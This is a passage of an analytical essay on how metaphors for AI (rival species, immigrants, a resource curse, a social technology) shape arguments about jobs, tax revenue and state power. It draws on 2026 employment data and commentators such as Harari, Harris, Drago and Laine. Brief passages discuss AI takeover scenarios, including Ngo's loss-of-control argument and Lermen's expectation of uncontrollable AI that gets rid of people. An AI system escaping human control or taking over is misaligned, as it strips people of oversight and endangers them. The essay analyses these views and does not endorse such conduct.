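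The research group AI Impacts has collected other objections. One is that a calculator is better than any human at arithmetic but has no power over people. Another is that humans may owe their position less to individual intelligence than to culture, which lets them store and pass on what they learn. The calculator is a weak counterexample, because Ngo is writing about general ability. The point about culture may even support his argument. Copies of an AI system could share what they learn much faster than people can, and Ngo expects replication and cultural learning among AI systems to matter in the development of superintelligence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, calls the species argument "very far from airtight logic", though he often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk.

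Comparing AI to a rival species gives readers no reason to think about ownership or wages, since nobody owns a rival species or pays it. Ngo does say in his conclusion that AI might make economic power more centralised. In 2020 he was inclined to give such arguments little credence because few people had examined them in depth, while takeover scenarios had received much more scrutiny. His reason for prioritising takeover therefore did not depend on the comparison, but it can perpetuate itself if researchers keep returning to the danger they have already studied most.

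### Immigrants who need no visas

The historian Yuval Noah Harari compared AIs to immigrants at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he began by arguing that AI is an agent and not a tool. People decide whether to use a knife to cut salad or to commit murder, he said, whereas AI is like a knife that decides for itself. He then said that every country would soon face an immigration crisis. The immigrants would be millions of AIs that are better than humans at writing love poems and at lying, and that travel at the speed of light without visas.

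Harari expects AI immigrants to bring benefits, including AI doctors, AI teachers and even AI border guards who keep out human immigrants. He drew his list of problems from the usual complaints that human immigrants take jobs, change the local culture and may be politically disloyal. "I'm not sure that's true of all human immigrants," he said, but he was sure that it would be true of AI. This is an unusually open case of transferring claims from one side of an analogy to the other, because the list already existed and Harari applied each item to AI.

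Culture gets more attention here than in most discussions of AI risk, and it is a separate concern from security, the economy and distribution. Harari asked how parents who dislike a child's immigrant boyfriend would feel about an AI boyfriend, and what happens to a religion based on a book when AI is the greatest expert on that book. The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026) put religion first in its headline.

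The neuroscientist Irene Tracey, who chaired the session, suggested that people might go on valuing human work even when AI does it better, just as a robot that outran Usain Bolt would impress them less than Bolt does, because they care about the struggle. Harari replied that humans never defined themselves by how fast they run, but they do define themselves by their ability to think. His reply answers her point about identity but leaves open whether customers will pay extra for a human author, nurse or teacher, which would save some jobs.

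Harari predicted that the AI immigrants would serve a corporation or government across the ocean, most probably in the United States or China. Divided loyalty in a human immigrant is a private feeling, and governments have often imagined it where it did not exist. The concern with AI is who controls the system. Suppose a European ministry drafts its laws with the help of an American model, and the company that runs it changes the model's answers on trade policy. The ministry would have a security problem even if the model had no loyalties. Officials would get further by asking about ownership, contracts and their power to switch suppliers than by asking about allegiance.

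Harari ended by asking leaders whether their countries would recognise AI immigrants as legal persons. A legal person is an entity with rights and duties in law, such as the right to own property or to sue. Many countries treat companies as legal persons, New Zealand has extended the status to rivers, and India to certain gods. Harari called these cases legal fictions, because human executives or trustees make the decisions. He argued that AI will soon be able to manage a bank account, file a lawsuit and run a company without a human making the decisions. But he said that AIs are "obviously not persons", because they have no body or mind.

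Harari's main worry was that other countries would force the decision on whether to recognize AIs as legal persons. If the United States granted legal personhood to millions of AIs and they started millions of companies, other governments would have to admit those companies or cut themselves off from part of the American economy. Harari told leaders to decide now. He said bots have acted as people on social media for at least ten years, and it is too late to ask whether they should have been allowed to.

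Human immigrants are legal persons from the moment they arrive, with or without a visa, while software remains property until a legislature changes the law. Comparing AI to immigrants therefore wrongly suggests that recognition is the normal next step. Governments also don't have to grant or refuse every right at once, because they set separate rules on who may direct a company, trade securities or own land. British law, for example, already requires every company to have at least one human director.

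In the same session, Harari told the story of Vortigern, a fifth-century British king who invited Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to help him fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, liked the country and took it over. Making the immigrants soldiers changes the risk to the loss of control that Ngo wrote about.

### Tristan Harris's two versions

Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, has used Amodei's phrase to warn about security on one programme and about jobs on another. On Glenn Beck's programme, Blaze Media reported, he asked listeners to imagine a new country appearing on the world map, populated by 10 million digital beings who are all capable of Nobel Prize-level work, never sleep, eat or complain, and work for less than the minimum wage. He said that if this happened tomorrow, it would be "a major national security threat"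 and also a major economic issue.

He gave the other version on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in November 2025, and Fortune reported it the following February. *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027* (Angelo, 2026) reports him saying that anyone who fears immigrants will take jobs should fear AI far more. He described AI as a flood of "digital immigrants" with the same Nobel-level ability and the same pay below the minimum wage, working at superhuman speed.

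The descriptions are nearly interchangeable. Low pay is central to a warning about jobs but odd in one about national security, since a hostile country would be no less dangerous if its people earned more. The descriptions differ in where Harris places the population. Putting it in its own country casts his listeners as citizens who might have to defend themselves, while moving it into theirs casts them as workers who might lose their jobs. Harris clearly believes in both dangers, and in a longer interview in March 2026 he listed wealth concentration, surveillance, misuse and rogue AI together. The comparison affected which danger he named first.

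He also called AI "NAFTA 2.0", after the North American Free Trade Agreement, which critics blame for job losses in the United States. In Harris's account, China did the manufacturing cheaply, and now a country of geniuses will do all the cognitive labour. Harris has merged two episodes. NAFTA was a deal between the United States, Canada and Mexico, as Angelo notes, and China's great expansion in trade came after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

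Even so, trade is a useful precedent for who gains and who loses. Cheap imports save most households a little money, while the job losses fall on particular industries and towns. A country can therefore gain overall while some of its people lose badly and may never recover, even if the winners could afford to compensate them. Trade is a weaker precedent for whether displaced workers can find other work. A worker who lost a factory job to imports could look for one in an office or a shop, but Harris, like Amodei, expects AI to take over many kinds of office work at once, which would leave few occupations to retrain people for.

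### Who receives the money

An example with invented numbers shows why cheap AI labour differs from cheap human labour. A million additional workers each produce $100,000 worth of goods and services a year, or $100 billion in total. If they are immigrants, they receive $70 billion in wages and their employers keep $30 billion. If AI systems do the same work, they cost $10 billion a year to run, and AI companies, employers and customers divide the remaining $90 billion. Output is equal in the two cases, but with AI nobody receives the $70 billion in wages. (Some of the running costs do pay for people, such as engineers and power-station staff.)

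How the $90 billion is divided depends on competition. If only one company has AI good enough for the work, it can charge employers just under the $70 billion that they would otherwise pay people. After running costs it makes almost $60 billion, and the employers are barely better off. If several companies sell equally good systems, they undercut one another until the price is close to $10 billion, and the employers keep about $90 billion. If the employers also compete hard, they have to cut their own prices. Assuming they still need their original $30 billion for buildings, equipment and a normal profit, customers save about $60 billion.

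| Who does the work (billions of dollars a year) | Workers | Running costs | AI companies | Employers | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| AI from a single supplier | 0 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| AI from competing suppliers, with little competition among employers | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| AI from competing suppliers, with strong competition among employers | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 60 |

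Most real markets fall somewhere between these extremes. French firms seem to expect something closer to the third row than the fourth. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, conducted between late February and early April 2026. Over the next three years, the firms expected larger productivity gains and a moderate fall in employment, but no significant fall in their selling prices. These expectations can be wrong, especially if a competitor cuts prices first.

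The fourth row is the best outcome for customers, but if the AI replaced a million people who already had jobs, each of them would lose an average of $70,000 a year. The $60 billion comes to $200 for each of 300 million customers. There would be a total gain, but the people who lost their salaries would be harmed unless they found other work or the government taxed some of the gain and passed it on to them.

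Harris also makes an argument about spending. On the podcast The Great Simplification in March 2026, he told Nate Hagens that companies pay employees, who then buy things from other companies, and that if companies pay AI firms instead, people won't have the money to buy goods. This is only partly right, because AI companies also spend money on data centres, chips, staff and dividends, and customers who pay lower prices can spend what they save on something else. The money therefore keeps circulating, though among fewer people. Rich shareholders tend to spend a smaller share of any extra income than workers do, which could weaken demand for everyday goods.

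Much of the money might also leave the country. The immigrants in the example could send $10 billion a year to relatives abroad and $60 billion in wages would still stay in the country, but if a foreign company were the only supplier of AI, nearly all of its $60 billion profit could go overseas. Harari's point about corporations across the ocean may therefore matter as much to a finance ministry as to an intelligence service. If a country did let AI systems own property, as he fears, the table would need another column for what the systems kept.

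### Where the immigrant comparison fails

Immigrants rent flats, buy food, pay taxes and raise children, all of which creates work for other people. This is one reason a million immigrants can arrive without putting a million locals out of work. An AI system needs chips and electricity but buys nothing for itself, so comparing AI to immigrants may understate the danger to jobs. Someone who has seen a city absorb many immigrants without mass unemployment could wrongly conclude that it would absorb AI in the same way.

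Immigrants also have rights. Most employers must pay them at least the minimum wage, which protects both the immigrants and the local workers they might otherwise undercut. Minimum wage laws don't cover AI systems, and nobody can unionise the systems or inspect their working hours. Border controls are just as hard to apply to AI, because a model can serve a country from a data centre abroad. Governments would have to rely on other tools, such as taxes, licences and rules for what public bodies may buy.

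A moral objection is that the comparison depends on hostility to real migrants. Harris's sentence works best on people who already believe that immigrants take jobs, and Harari's remark about the boyfriend only works if listeners recognise the prejudice. Neither man endorses these views. Harari has publicly doubted the complaints, and he criticised the United States for urging countries to close their borders to human immigrants while opening them to American AI. But repeating the comparison still links immigration with threat, which harms people who have nothing to do with AI. Listeners who reject the prejudice may also reject the warning about AI.

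Counting copies as individuals is misleading here too, as it was with the country of geniuses. Immigrants disagree with one another, but a single update can change a million copies of a model overnight. This makes Harari's fears about culture more plausible in one respect, because a whole country could take advice from what is effectively one source. Copying also makes the comparison to a labour market less accurate. Employers have to offer more to attract human workers when demand rises, whereas an AI company starts more copies and can delete them when demand falls. The company therefore chooses the number of "immigrants" from hour to hour, within the limits of its chips.

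Harris has a reply to people who would prefer a more exact description. In the Hagens interview, he said that most people know AI as a blinking cursor that explains why the washing machine has broken or why the baby is burping. It seems helpful about 99% of the time, so they can't see how it could "go rogue", and a long list of dangers overwhelms them and makes them shut down. They already understand competition for jobs, and the immigrant comparison lets them apply that understanding to AI even if they never study how it works.

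That is a good reason to talk about labour in familiar terms, but a weaker one to talk about immigrants, since a speaker could say just as clearly that AI may do the work of millions of people without collecting their wages. Harris also bases his account of why audiences stop listening on his own experience as a campaigner.

### What had happened to jobs by late 2026

Both Harari and Harris predicted that AI would take many human jobs. Economic theory also allows for AI to increase employment. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from DG Trésor, the French Treasury, explains that AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but can also make workers more productive and so increase the demand for labour. DG Trésor concluded in June that studies could not yet determine the total effect.

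*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence. It uses records from the payroll company ADP for firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could do their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, compared with about 4% in the most exposed group. This is slower growth, not the mass displacement of workers implied by comparing AI to a wave of immigrants.

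Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs, and that base pay had changed little. They also found that employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people used Claude to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where people used it to assist their own work. Economists similarly ask whether human immigrants replace local workers or make them more productive.

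These results don't prove that AI caused the gap. The gap remained when the economists left out technology firms, and when they allowed for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. But it shrank when they accounted for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms. In their 2026 summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the economists call the patterns descriptive and say the question of cause is not yet settled.

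Harris and the press have been less careful. Fortune's article on digital immigrants said that a Stanford study showed AI "causing" a 13% decline in jobs for early-career workers. In March, Harris told Hagens that the researchers could attribute a 16% loss to AI "with high confidence". Both numbers come from earlier versions of the same research and measure a decline relative to jobs less exposed to AI.

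The French results are broadly similar. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer permanent contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations and said that the easier a job is to do from home, the easier it is to automate. That fits Harari's picture of workers who arrive through a cable, although remote work did not explain the American gap.

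Canada is the main counterexample. Statistics Canada has found little evidence that AI is to blame for a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense (*Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Another of its studies, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that as of December 2025, employment had generally grown regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. The Bank of Canada did find a growing risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations, mainly because unemployed people were finding it harder to get hired, but it measured that rise from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

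The comparison with immigrants was right to direct attention to jobs but wrong about who would lose out. In the American and French data, people with jobs have mostly kept them, and the likely losers are people looking for their first job. People who fear immigration usually worry instead that newcomers will take jobs from existing workers. The American data on base pay also don't show the fall in wages that cheap labour was predicted to cause. More capable systems could still change both results.

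For now, the pattern is a problem for governments preparing for mass layoffs. In many countries, unemployment insurance depends on previous work, so a graduate who has not found a first job may not qualify.

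## AI as a source of wealth that frees rulers from their people

Governments could change their unemployment insurance so that such graduates qualify. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine ask whether governments would still have a reason to do so if AI did most of the work. They borrow Amodei's phrase, likening AI to a foreign nation of cheap, capable workers. But while Amodei's security adviser worries about what that nation might do to the state, Drago and Laine worry about what the state might do to its own citizens once it can live off AI's work.

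Their title refers to the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has more than $24 trillion worth of minerals in the ground, yet in 2024 almost three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day.

### What a government needs from its people

According to Drago and Laine, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their rulers' hold on power by voting or rebelling. The financial reason is strong in most rich countries. In 2022, company taxes supplied on average only 11.5% of the revenue of OECD members, most of which are rich democracies. Most of the rest came from people, through social security contributions and taxes on their pay and spending.

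A government that depends on such taxes earns more when its people earn more, so even a selfish one will want good schools, roads and courts. To use invented numbers, suppose 12 years of school cost $120,000 per pupil and raise later pay by $20,000 a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $240,000, twice what it spent. If AI does the work and the former pupil earns nothing extra, the government gets nothing back and needs another reason to pay for the school.

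Oil wealth already partly frees the rulers of oil states from depending on their people. These states need wells, pipelines and ports, and they sell mostly to foreigners, so a better-educated population adds little to their income. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on other states. Companies that build or use AI would make most of the profits, which governments would tax. More power stations and data centres would then raise tax revenue, but more schools would not. Competition between states would also discourage spending on people, because a country that spent its AI taxes on a universal basic income could fall behind one that spent them on computing power.

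| | State that taxes wages | Oil state | State that taxes AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of revenue | Workers, shoppers and ordinary firms | Oil, sold mostly abroad | Companies that build or use AI |
| What the government must provide to get it | Schools, transport, courts, open markets | Wells, pipelines, ports | Land, electricity, chips, data centres |
| What it still needs people for | Almost everything | The army, the civil service and some of the oil work | Very little, once robots are good enough |
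| Financial reason to develop people's skills | Higher tax revenue | Oil will run out or lose its value | None |

Drago and Laine think the curse would be stronger with AI than with oil. An oil state's soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and its rulers have to prepare for the oil to run out. AI could replace the soldiers and officials, and it would keep improving.

They also predicted in April 2025 that companies would hire fewer beginners before dismissing anyone. American payroll data on young workers fit that prediction so far. But the curse concerns governments, and graduates' trouble finding work is not evidence that any government has lost interest in educating people.

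### Oil states that looked after their people

Drago and Laine propose a test for when the curse is taking hold, which is that a state's revenue looks more like that of Norway, Congo or Saudi Arabia than like the OECD average. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, Saudi Arabia gets 75% from oil, and Congo gets about a third from mining. Yet Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 for every Norwegian, so a state that met this condition could turn out like Norway or like Congo. The test identifies governments that have the means to neglect their people, whether or not they do.

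Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to its having been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. They cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states which were already fairly democratic did not. This should be some comfort to Americans, but Drago and Laine are less reassured, because few states are as well run as Norway and political freedom had declined worldwide for 19 straight years.

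Norway is also a much milder case than the one they fear. Norwegians kept their jobs when the oil arrived, and about 70% of the state's revenue still comes from other sources, so the government has never had to decide whether to support a population whose work had no economic value.

Some autocracies have looked after their people too. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and had each been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog found that autocrats who face a credible threat of revolt use welfare to placate their people. Drago and Laine accept this, but they expect AI surveillance and armed drones to make revolt hopeless, and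 point out that a ruler who gives in to pressure can return to repression later.

Simon Lermen, commenting online on *The Intelligence Curse*, doubted the standard account of the resource curse, arguing that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the pair to prove that good institutions made the difference. In reply, the authors cited political scientists such as Terry Lynn Karl, who argued that a state's sources of revenue affect how its institutions develop, and noted that Karl's argument has nearly 5,000 citations. The citations show that the argument is well known but don't prove it right. The comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea is better evidence, since the two had similar incomes and types of government, but it suggests that resource wealth leaves rulers a choice.

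Other disputes about the resource curse matter less here. In *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, the economist Jeffrey Frankel (2026) rejects the idea that oil and gas production necessarily crowds out manufacturing, citing the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway. Drago and Laine could accept this, because their argument is about rulers who can ignore their citizens, and it would still apply in a country where manufacturing thrives.

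AI also differs from oil in needing constant investment, which weakens the comparison. An oil field keeps most of its value if its owner does nothing for a year, while an AI company that stopped investing for that long would lose its customers to better or cheaper models. As in the earlier wage example, competition would leave AI companies with less profit for the state to tax. Drago and Laine instead assume that a few companies and states will control AI. Competition wouldn't make people's work valuable again, though, so tax revenue from wages would shrink either way.

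### Voters who do not work

Pensioners are the best counterexample to the theory, because they do no paid work but democracies spend heavily on them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) notes that poverty among old people in the United States fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, and cites research that attributes the whole decline to higher Social Security benefits. Carvalho thinks governments can't afford the welfare state in its present form but can't dismantle it either. If retired people can defend their incomes by voting, people whom AI has replaced may be able to do the same.

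Workers pay for pensions, in the United States through a tax on wages. If most people stopped working, voters would have to get that money from a small number of very large companies. Carvalho expects those companies to gain power over government spending, because a government that has lost its income tax would have to make a deal with them.

He also gives a historical reason to doubt that elections would be enough. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, he argues, European elites shared wealth and power because they feared revolution and because strikes and riots would stop their factories. Elites with AI workers and robot guards would have less to fear. These pressures may explain why democracy spread, but democratic institutions can survive after the pressures that created them are gone. Today's democracies also have an advantage that Equatorial Guinea did not have in 1971, because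 closing a school that parents already rely on is much harder than never building one.

Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse, but they don't think it is sufficient. Carvalho suggests filling some seats in the legislature by lot, and *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an online response to Drago and Laine, similarly proposes citizens' assemblies. A company can't easily cultivate a legislator years in advance if nobody knows who will be chosen. But members chosen this way would still need government revenue from the same few companies.

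### Whether loss of control would come first

Lermen mainly objected that AI would become uncontrollable before the curse could take effect. An AI that can do every job can also do the jobs at companies that can make military, chemical or biological weapons, so a fully automated economy would already contain very dangerous AI. Major AI companies don't understand how existing systems work inside, yet they are trying to build ones that improve themselves. Lermen expects the result to be AI that gets rid of people, and he finds it hard to worry about jobs in the meantime.

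The authors agreed that their concerns would be irrelevant if a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people with harmful goals, killed everyone in 2027. But they thought it quite possible that people would keep control of AI and use it to stage a coup, or that states would fight each other with AI and care little about the civilians they no longer needed. They thought somebody should work on those cases too.

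Lermen is right that AI able to do every job would be dangerous, but whether people would lose control of it also depends on its goals and how well its makers can restrain it. The curse could begin before full automation. A government's incentives would start to change when a large part of its revenue shifted from wages to AI profits, and that could happen while robots were still poor at manual jobs such as plumbing.

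Another reader thought the authors were relying on slow economic forces, and that a coup, propaganda or lobbying was a more likely route to disaster. The authors answered that economic pressure works faster when technology changes faster, that its effects can appear suddenly in a crisis, as many changes to the state did during the world wars, and that leaders who foresee the change will act before the pressure forces them to. They added that coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic role. The reader replied, correctly, that speed and crises would help a plotter just as much. A few officers with an obedient robot army could take over a country where everyone still had a job. For anyone deciding what to work on first, this objection is stronger than Lermen's, because the reader accepts that people stay in control of AI and still ranks other dangers above lost wages.

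### Avert, diffuse, democratise

Drago and Laine propose three kinds of remedy. To *avert* catastrophes, they want governments to fund defences on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into production. These would include screening DNA orders, monitoring sewage for new diseases, making software more secure, and researching how to keep AI under control. To *diffuse* AI, they want developers to build tools that make workers more productive, and later to give each person AI agents that earn money for them. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, which would rule out the AI-run companies that Harari warned about. To *democratise* institutions, they propose campaign finance reform, faster courts and legislatures, and perhaps a public fund that owns shares in highly automated companies and pays dividends to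 citizens.

Security comes first in this list partly for a political reason. Drago and Laine fear that after an AI-assisted plague or attack, frightened governments would put all advanced AI under one authority. They write that locking down the AI companies is the most likely way to trigger the curse, since whoever ran the single project would control both the technology and most of the economy. A security adviser might see such a project as the safest option. Drago and Laine would worry less about rules on testing, as long as several companies remained independent.

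One weakness of the plan is that spreading powerful AI widely also gives it to anyone who wants to make a virus. Diffusion is only safe if the defences work, and nobody knows in advance whether they will. The authors also concede that tools for workers are a temporary fix, because AI will eventually do better working alone. People would then depend on what they own and how they vote, so the public fund may matter more than its place near the end of the list suggests.

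### Who controls the people who control AI

Carvalho reaches similar conclusions with a different argument. He opens with an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots* in which a superintelligent yogurt takes over the United States. He suggests that the yogurt could represent the human elite who gain new powers from AI, rather than AI itself, as most viewers would assume. He claims that fear of "malicious superintelligence and killer robots" has overshadowed the political and economic risks.

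His case rests on three processes that could each magnify the effects of AI. He describes them in words rather than equations, and he calls the worst outcome a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but extremely bad.

The first is economic concentration. To stay ahead of China, the American government exempts AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, and helps to finance them. With cheaper capital than anyone else, the AI companies buy up power suppliers, chipmakers and firms that sell AI products. Companies that use AI also become vulnerable to their suppliers. For example, once an accounting firm has dismissed its accountants and rebuilt its business around one supplier's AI, that supplier can raise its price and take most of the firm's profit.

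Carvalho then describes how elites could stop needing everyone else. Today, a family that owns a car factory has to hire people and sell cars, and the government taxes it at every stage. With advanced AI, the family could convert the factory to make robots that cook, clean, farm and build for the household. Nothing would be bought or sold, so there would be no transactions to tax. This is the least convincing part of the paper, because a family that made everything for itself would give up the benefits of trade, and a government could still tax its land and robots if it were willing and able to collect.

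His third process is a collapse in human skills, which could help AI catch up with people. Suppose an AI model improves from beating 50% of programmers to beating 85%. Some students decide programming is no longer worth learning, so the next generation is less skilled and the same model beats 95% of them. Companies then automate more, and even fewer students learn to program.

Carvalho's argument about concentration depends on advanced AI remaining expensive. He finished the paper just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model reportedly trained for $5.58 million, and he acknowledges that cheap AI would greatly weaken the leading companies. The other two processes would continue even if AI were cheap.

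Carvalho offers less support for his claim that fear of superintelligence has overshadowed other risks. He cites science fiction films, warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and a June 2023 survey in which 42% of chief executives thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. This evidence shows that the fear was common, but not that it reduced concern about anything else. Yet he also writes that economists worry mainly about jobs, and he cites a 2023 survey in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major effect on workers. He adds that Washington cared more about accelerating AI than containing it. If so, rivalry with China may have overshadowed both kinds of risk.

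### Countries with no AI company to tax

The curse in its pure form requires a government that can collect the profits from AI, and most governments could not. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, published in the magazine Asterisk, Anton Leicht counts 193 countries without a company that builds the most advanced models. Their governments could lose tax revenue from wages without gaining any from AI. These governments would still need their people, but both the governments and the people would be poorer than they might have been.

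Leicht argues that this could happen even if AI were perfectly safe and did exactly what its makers intended. Suppose an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI that is polite, accurate and secure. The bank's customers are happy, and there is no accident or misuse for a safety test to detect. But the Philippines loses the wages and the tax on them, while the United States can tax the AI company's profits, and more call centres close as the AI improves.

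Americans who lose their jobs have some protection that people in other countries lack, because they can vote for a government with the power to tax, restrict or even seize the AI companies. Carvalho adds that foreign governments would struggle to tax American AI companies, which can move their profits. For example, a local subsidiary might earn $100 million and pay $90 million of it to a sister company in a tax haven for the right to use the model. At a 25% tax rate, the local government would collect $2.5 million instead of $25 million.

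Access to the best models is uncertain too. According to Leicht, Anthropic first released Claude Mythos 5 in April 2026 to a list of US organisations only, and the US government intervened when the company wanted to expand the list. The Trump administration later used export controls in a dispute with Anthropic, effectively cutting off global access to Claude Fable 5. Leicht reports that a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model, and he thinks the effects of a permanent lag of that length could quickly compound.

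Carvalho wants other advanced countries to develop their own AI to preserve the balance of power. But Leicht thinks developing its own AI is the most likely way for a middle power, such as France or Japan, to end up on the periphery. Such a country would lack the computing power to keep up and would have to force its firms to buy inferior domestic AI. A carmaker with worse AI than its foreign competitors would then need protection itself, and so would its suppliers. Taiwan and South Korea did shelter their industries and later rejoined world markets successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time.

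Leicht would rather these countries bargain for access. They could offer land, electricity and political support for American data centres in exchange for a guaranteed share of the AI that runs there. They could also specialise in what an AI economy will still need, such as the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines or German and Japanese manufacturing. At home, he recommends Denmark's approach, in which firms can dismiss workers easily but the state pays them generous temporary benefits and retrains them. He admits that his strategy means depending deeply on another country's technology. The export controls he describes show how risky that is, though a host country would at least have the data centres on its own soil.

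The disagreement is about how often second-best AI is good enough. A year-old model can probably summarise hospital records, but it may not protect a power grid from attackers who have the newest one. A country could therefore build or adapt cheaper models for most public services and bargain for access to frontier models where it faces a direct opponent.

### Labour's share of American income

In the United States, where many of the AI profits would go, income has been shifting from workers to owners. Employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned from producing goods and services, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department data cited in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The article adds that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received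 less than half. Drago and Laine mention a gradual fall in labour's share as one form the curse could take early on.

However, the decline began long before AI could do much office work. Carvalho wrote in January 2025 that labour's share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression, and he blamed manufacturing's move to China and weakening unions. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) also points to long-term changes in productivity and technology.

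Profits have risen in industries that have little to do with AI. The economist Dean Baker (2026) reports in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* that after-tax profits grew from 5.8% of GDP in 2000 to 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026. Between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, they rose by 303% in computers and electronics, 292% in chemicals (largely drugs) and 590% in fossil fuels. The increase has sped up lately, with 1.5 of the 6.4 percentage points coming after the end of 2024. AI may have contributed, but the totals don't separate its effect from those of energy prices, drug prices or tax changes.

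Even if AI alone caused labour's share of income to fall, that would not confirm the theory. The share can fall while wages rise, as long as profits rise faster, and it doesn't measure where the government gets its revenue or how it treats people who have stopped paying taxes. Stronger evidence would be a government that came to depend on AI companies for its revenue, cut spending on schools and benefits that it could still afford, and stayed in power against the wishes of most voters.

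## AI as a market, a bureaucracy or an ordinary technology

Drago and Laine describe AI as a foreign nation of workers, but their theory requires only a machine that earns its owners a lot of money. Some social scientists and computer scientists would drop the comparison to a nation altogether. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans write in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025) that it is "fundamentally misconceived" to discuss large models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, as intelligent agents. They compare these models to print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what other people know.

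They also suggest why people see minds in these systems. Large social systems are hard to think about, so people turn them into characters. Journalists write that the markets are nervous, and the law treats companies as persons. Storytellers have long used invented characters to pass on information, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors of Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit. If they are right, asking whether a country of geniuses is hostile is a bit like asking whether the stock market is hostile.

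This explains how people could see agents where there are none, but it doesn't show that there are none. For that, the article relies on a separate claim that intelligent agents perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their beliefs and set themselves new goals, while large models only sample and generate text and images. In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues accepted that a future system might do everything an agent does, but thought existing attempts were very far from it.

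### Summaries and what they leave out

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a market price compresses a huge amount of detail into one number. If a drought ruins the wheat harvest, flour becomes more expensive, and bakers use less of it even if they have never heard of the drought. An election result compresses opinions in a similar way. Such summaries are *lossy*, meaning that they lose information that nobody can recover from them, and sometimes that information matters. Before 2008, for example, central banks tracked the economy through a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building.

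Farrell and colleagues see a large model as a lossy summary of much of what people have written, which users can rearrange. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter draws on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants and on the judgments of workers whom AI companies pay to rate answers. This view draws attention to how the gains from AI are divided. The conflict between writers who want a good price for their work and distributors who want to get it cheaply is as old as publishing, but now a few companies own systems that can process nearly all of that work at once, and they may be able to keep most of the gains.

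Farrell and Shalizi developed the argument in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a simplified representation of something complicated a *coarse-graining* and want researchers to find out what each one omits and who benefits.

Their historical example comes from the historian William Cronon. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that distant buyers could judge its quality without inspecting it. The grades made a national market possible and changed the relationship between farmers and the owners of grain elevators, the warehouses that bought the crop. As an invented example, suppose top-grade wheat needs a quality score of at least 80 and sells for $1 a bushel, while anything lower sells for 80 cents. An elevator owner buys one bushel that scores 90 for $1 and two that score 75 for 80 cents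 each, then mixes them. The mixture scores 80, so all three bushels sell for $1 each, and the owner makes 40 cents that the farmers don't share.

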